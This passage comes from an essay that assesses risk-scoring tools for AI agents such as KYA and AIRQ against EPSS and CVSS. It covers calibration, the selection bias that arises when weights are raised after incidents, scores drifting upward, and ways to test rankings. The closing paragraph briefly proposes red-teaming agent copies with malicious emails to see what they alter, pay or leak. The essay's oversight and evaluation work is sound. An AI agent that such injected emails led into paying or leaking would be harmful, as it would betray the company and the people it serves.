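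The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that missing probability. It uses records of real exploitation to predict how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS comes from FIRST, the association of security teams that also maintains CVSS. People can check its estimates against what attackers later do. If EPSS gives each of 200 flaws a 5% chance, attackers should exploit about 10 of them within 30 days. A company still needs CVSS as well, because EPSS doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do.

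AIRQ partly merges the two ideas again. It adds 2 points to a factor for a published flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7, even if nobody has ever exploited it, and the same 2 points for a documented real-world incident.

An EPSS for agents would be harder to build. The same software flaw can exist on thousands of companies' machines, so there are many chances to see whether attackers use it. The accounts-payable agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, so its record is weak evidence about another company's agent. Even the same product can differ between customers, and Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring it both as the vendor ships it and as the customer sets it up. Companies could still pool incidents by type of agent, such as all agents that can both edit bank details and submit payments.

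Quadri hopes to calibrate KYA's weights with summary data from its users. That would help only if the data included cases of real harm. If the data were mainly KYA's own detections, they would show only whether KYA's score for settings agreed with its score for behaviour.

After a serious incident at a company, KYA also identifies the factors that contributed to the agent's score and proposes higher weights for them, which a person must approve. Because this method considers only agents that had incidents, it can propose a higher weight for a factor that is just as common among the other agents. Suppose 1,900 of a company's 2,000 agents run in production, which adds 15 points in KYA, and so do 38 of the 40 agents that had incidents. The share is 95% among agents with and without incidents, so the factor doesn't help predict which agents will cause trouble.

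Customers can only make KYA's rules stricter, so if a company's own data showed that a default was too high, only an administrator of the whole platform could reduce it. This protects against careless or malicious changes, but it also means that the scores of a company's agents will tend to rise towards the cap of 100.

### The case for ranking without prediction

A reasonable answer to much of this is that the scores are for deciding what to look at first. Dutta and Moharir call theirs a triage signal, not a certification. Neelou and colleagues describe an agent's place in their quadrant as the start of a conversation about risk. A score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability to be useful in this way. Analysts have to review agents in some order, and serious incidents are too rare to wait for. An agent that could empty a bank account also deserves attention even if it is very unlikely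 to do so.

The scores need to rank agents better than a company could without them. Even a better ranking doesn't justify every use of the scores. KYA's default policy holds back agents that score 85 or more until someone approves them, and Neelou and colleagues suggest setting minimum quadrant requirements for different business uses. Both uses depend on a cut-off, so a company needs evidence that agents on either side of it differ.

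The invented company could test the ranking without waiting a year. It would give reviewers a mix of the 50 agents with the highest scores and 50 chosen at random from those that fit the simple rule, without telling them why each was picked. At half an hour per agent, the review would take 50 hours. If the reviewers found serious problems in 20 of the high-scoring agents and 18 of the others, the company would have little reason to pay for the score.

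Reviewers who only read settings might repeat the scorer's assumptions. A better test would run copies of the agents on dummy data, send each the same kinds of malicious email, and record what it changed, paid or gave away. This would take much longer than half an hour per agent, but it would measure something that isn't already in the formula.
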